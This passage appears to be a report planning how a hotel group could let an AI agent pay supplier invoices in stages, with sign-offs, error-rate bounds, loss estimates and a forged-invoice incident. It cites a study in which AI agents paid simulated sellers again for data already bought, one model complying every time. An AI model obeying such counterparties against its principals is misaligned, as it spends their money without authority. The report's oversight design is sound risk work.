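| 6. Never delegated | None: a person changes bank details, adds suppliers and sets the agent's limits | No evidence is enough | Every attempt from the agent's account fails |

The second table gives the conditions attached to each stage. The head of accounts is the deployment owner.

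| Stage | Protection tested first | Open items allowed | Expiry | Signatories | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test system cannot reach a bank | Faults that cannot affect a payment | 60 days | Supplier, head of accounts, risk manager | A new version starts again |
| 2 | The agent's account cannot change a record | The same, plus layouts the agent passes to a clerk | 3 months | Head of accounts, risk manager, owner of the accounting system | Any change to a record: back to stage 1 |
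| 3 | The agent cannot release its own draft | As in stage 2 | 6 months | As in stage 2, plus the payments supervisor | A draft to a wrong account: back to stage 2 |
| 4 | Caps, hold, duplicate check and cut-off | None that could affect a payment | 9 months | As in stage 3, plus the finance director | A payment to a wrong account, or a new model: back to stage 3 |
| 5 | The same controls at the new limits | As in stage 4 | 12 months | As in stage 4 | A wrong payment above €500: back to stage 4; a wrong account or a new model: back to stage 3 |
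| 6 | The agent's account lacks each permission | None | Never; testers repeat the attempts every year | Finance director, risk manager | Any successful attempt: the agent stops |

The supplier's test should include records that change while the agent is working. In an invoice task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent compares six invoices with orders and receipts and posts only those that match. When the agent first reads one of the receipts, the test corrects that receipt for rejected units, so an invoice that seemed to match no longer does. In another version, the system answers the first posting only with "submitted". The agent has to check the ledger to see what happened, or it might pay the same invoice again.

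The hotel group shouldn't combine the results into one score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests invoice screening on 60 invoices and counts missed faults separately, as the costly error, but its final score averages four measures. Suppose 10 of the 60 invoices were faulty and an agent flagged 8 of them, with perfect reasons and no false alarms. It would score about 93 percent while letting a fifth of the faulty invoices through. Stage 1 therefore has a separate criterion for duplicates and changed bank accounts.

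Shadow running on 1,000 invoices takes five weeks. Five errors in 1,000 would rule out an error rate much above 1 percent, which is better than the median rate in APQC's benchmark. The group also learns its own clerks' error rate, and if they make only two mistakes in 1,000, the agent is allowed no more than two.

Stage 3 takes 15 weeks if the agent drafts every invoice, or 19 if it passes a fifth of them to clerks. Even an agent that is wrong on only 0.02 percent of invoices would fail this test 45 percent of the time, so the group allows one more attempt after a repair. With two attempts, an agent that is wrong on 0.1 percent of invoices has almost a 10 percent chance of passing.

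The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to which invoices it should pass to a clerk. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two models on invoices and order forms. They wanted to accept as many fields as possible without human review while keeping the error rate among those fields to 10 percent. Using the models' own confidence signals, they could accept at most 7 percent of the fields. When they added checks on legibility, position on the page and arithmetic, and compared the two models' answers, they could accept 49 to 72 percent. But a 10 percent error rate is a hundred times the group's 0.1 percent, so the group would need to measure how well such checks work at its own standard.

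At stage 4, a fixed program outside the agent blocks any payment that repeats a supplier, invoice number and amount. Only about half of the invoices will probably qualify for payment without a clerk. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026), a survey of 194 managers, found that 65 percent of invoices were linked to a purchase order and 20 percent had an exception, a problem someone had to sort out. If exceptions are equally common with and without an order, about 52 percent of invoices have an order and no exception.

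The ban at stage 6 preserves an old control. Companies usually have different people add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, so one dishonest employee can't invent a supplier and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to do all three combines those controls in a single identity. The hotel group's agent approves and releases small payments, but people still create the orders, the receipts and the supplier list it relies on.

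### The expected loss and what it leaves out

The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate after 3,000 drafts without a failure. At that rate, an agent paying all 10,000 invoices would make 10 wrong payments a year. At €200 each, the expected loss would be €2,000, compared with €30,000 at the median company's error rate.

But the agent pays only some of the invoices by itself. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 are above €500 and average €900, and the other 9,200 average about €140. If half of each group qualifies, the agent will make 4,600 small payments a year at stage 4. Only about 1,400 of the 3,000 clean drafts were for small invoices that qualify, so the bound for these payments is about 0.2 percent. This again allows about 10 wrong payments, but they now average €140 each, so the expected loss is €1,400.

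The largest possible loss is much greater. No single payment can exceed €500, but a failure could use up the whole €4,000 cap every day. If an accountant checks all the payments each Friday, the group could lose €20,000 in a week, ten times the €2,000. The finance director should sign only if the group can bear that loss. Without the payment limit, one case of the average size reported by UK Finance would cost more than 11 years of expected losses.

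Averages are also misleading when one fault affects many invoices. Jin and colleagues found that many reading errors are systematic, meaning the model returns the same wrong value every time, so comparing five runs doesn't reveal them. Suppose the laundry bills ten hotels every day by weight, so the agent has no fixed order total to check each bill against. The laundry redesigns its invoice, and the agent starts adding the previous day's balance of €140 to each bill. It overpays by €1,400 a day, which brings its daily total to about €3,980, and the cap doesn't stop it. By Friday it has overpaid €7,000. All 3,000 clean drafts came from before the redesign, so they were no evidence that the agent could read the new layout.

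A small random sample is good at catching this kind of fault. The agent makes about 18 payments a day. If a clerk checks five of them during the one-day hold, the chance that at least one is a laundry bill is over 99 percent. The clerk can then stop the rest before the money leaves. The same five checks would usually miss an error that affects one payment a month.

### The supplier replaces the model

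Three months into stage 4, the supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the agent's model. While the old model keeps working, the group spends a week testing the replacement on the 700 recorded invoices and five weeks running it in shadow. That leaves more than two weeks for questions and signatures. The new model then starts at stage 3, where clerks release every payment until it has produced 3,000 clean drafts of its own.

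The results from Chen and colleagues are a good reason not to carry over the old model's record, even if both models come from the same company. Simulated sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet had passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested staying within a budget, so a test of only ordinary purchases could have missed this weakness.

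BlockRun built the benchmark and also runs the paid service the models worked through. It scored each model only once on each task, and nine refusals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Still, the difference between nine refusals and none is too large to ignore. The group's duplicate check would have stopped either model from paying the same invoice number twice, which is a reason to keep that check outside the agent.

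Going back to stage 3 for fifteen weeks would cost about €480. Gosmar and Zenezini report that a person takes about 45 seconds to review a flagged invoice, compared with 120 seconds to process one by hand. At stage 4, clerks avoid reviewing 4,600 payments a year but still check five a day, which saves about 42 hours a year at 45 seconds per review. Over fifteen weeks, that saving is about 12 hours of clerks' time, valued at €40 an hour.

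Frequent replacements are a bigger problem for stage 5. The first four stages take 50 weeks, plus a week allowed for each of the four sign-offs. An agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which lasted 14 months, would have had at most about six weeks at stage 5.

### A forged invoice gets through

A criminal breaks into a plumber's email account and finds messages about two real jobs at one of the hotels. Posing as the plumber, the criminal asks the group to update the plumber's bank details, and an employee does so without phoning the plumber to check. The criminal then sends a €480 invoice for each job, and each invoice matches a real order and receipt.

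Both invoices should have gone to a clerk because the plumber's bank account had changed in the previous 90 days. But an overnight import had overwritten the date of the change, so the agent treated the plumber as a known supplier and paid €960. The real plumber asked for the money four weeks later.

The payments supervisor moves the agent back to stage 3 that day and calls the bank. An accountant lists every change of bank details in the past year and phones those suppliers on numbers the group already had. This check matters more than the €960, because the clerks who pay the group's large invoices use the same supplier list. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (Association for Financial Professionals, 2026) observes that such criminals exploit familiar processes and small breakdowns in verification.

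Investigators find nothing wrong with how the agent read or matched the invoices, so the 3,000 clean drafts remain good evidence. The employee's phone call and the 90-day rule both failed. The engineers repair the import, change a dummy supplier's account, run the import overnight, and confirm that the supplier's next payment is referred to a clerk. The signatories can then restore stage 4 without a new 15-week test. If the agent had instead ignored a mismatch between the account number on the invoices and the one on file, the group would have had to retest it on forged invoices.

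### What the plan costs

The table gives rough estimates of the staff time needed for testing and sign-offs, both for the whole plan and for a shorter one that stops at stage 3, where clerks still release every payment. Each sign-off takes five people three hours.

| Work | All stages | Stages 1 to 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the 700 recorded invoices | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| Reviewing shadow decisions | 20 hours | 20 hours |
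| Testing the limits | 60 hours | 20 hours |
| Planting errors and tracking results | 25 hours | 15 hours |
| Sign-offs | 60 hours | 30 hours |
| Total | 200 hours | 120 hours |
| Cost at €60 an hour | €12,000 | €7,200 |
| Clerks' time saved each year, at €40 an hour | About €10,000 | About €8,300 |

Most of the saving comes at stage 3. If the agent drafts all 10,000 invoices and each then takes 45 seconds instead of 120, the clerks save 208 hours a year. Stage 4 saves only 42 more hours, worth about €1,700, and at the bound it adds an expected loss of €1,400.

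Stage 5 is not worth the risk for this group. It would let the agent pay 400 larger invoices a year without a clerk's approval, which would save less than five hours of work, worth under €200. The 300 clean drafts of larger invoices support an upper bound of only 1 percent on the error rate. That could mean up to four wrong payments a year at €900 each, or €3,600.

A 45-second review costs €0.50 and a wrong larger payment costs €900, so dropping the review makes sense only if the error rate is below about 0.06 percent. The group would need about 5,400 clean drafts to show that, which would take more than 13 years. If a manager instead now spends ten minutes approving each large invoice, at a cost of €15, the highest acceptable error rate is 1.7 percent, and 300 clean drafts are enough.

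The agent makes its first payment without a clerk after about six months. Because of this delay, the group also loses about 66 hours of savings, worth €2,600, compared with starting at stage 4 on the first day. That is much less than the cost of the testing, because the agent already provides most of the time savings while it drafts.

Clerks' time is only part of the cost of an invoice. In Bartolini's survey, an invoice costs $9.90 in total and takes 11.6 days to process, on average. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) reports that costs at the best performers are 79 percent lower than at their peers. An agent would save a far smaller share, because Ardent Partners picks its best performers partly for their low costs, and more of their suppliers send electronic invoices. If an agent did save 79 percent of $9.90 on every invoice, six months of delay would cost the group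 nearly $40,000.

### When a lighter plan, or no agent, is better

On these figures, the hotel group should stop at stage 3. Testing the remaining stages would cost another €4,800, and if the agent's error rate is at the bound, stage 4 would gain the group only about €300 a year. If the real error rate is 0.02 percent, the gain rises to about €1,550 a year, and the group would recover the cost in about three years. The group would probably have to replace the model before then.

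The shorter plan can also drop the requirement for 3,000 clean drafts, since a clerk still releases each payment. 199 clean drafts, which the agent produces in a week, are enough to show that its drafts are wrong less often than the median company's payments. The group should keep planting errors, because its safety now depends on whether the clerks read what they release.

A company with 100,000 similar invoices a year should reach the opposite conclusion about stage 4. In the same 15 weeks, its agent would produce 30,000 drafts, and if all were clean, the expected loss at the bound would still be about €1,400 a year. But stage 4 would save about €17,000 a year of the clerks' time if they checked the same share of payments. The tests of the limits would take about as long as at the hotel group.

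Some companies may not need an agent. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, created the books of fictional Brazilian companies, hid errors in them and priced each missed error by the fines it could bring. With clean documents, a program of fixed rules lost an average of R$108 (Brazilian reais) per company, while the best agent lost R$5,699. With badly scanned documents, the rules lost R$4,937 and the best agent R$5,986. In a later, exploratory experiment, the cheapest arrangement used an AI model only to transcribe each page and left the decisions to the rules.

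These were tax audits of invented companies, so the amounts don't carry over to hotel invoices. When the researchers reworded the documents, the rules missed all 15 errors that depended on a date in an unfamiliar format, while the agent found every one. But a programmer can add a date format in an afternoon. The hotel group could use fixed rules to pay invoices that arrive electronically and match an order exactly, and use the agent to draft answers for the fifth of invoices that have a problem.
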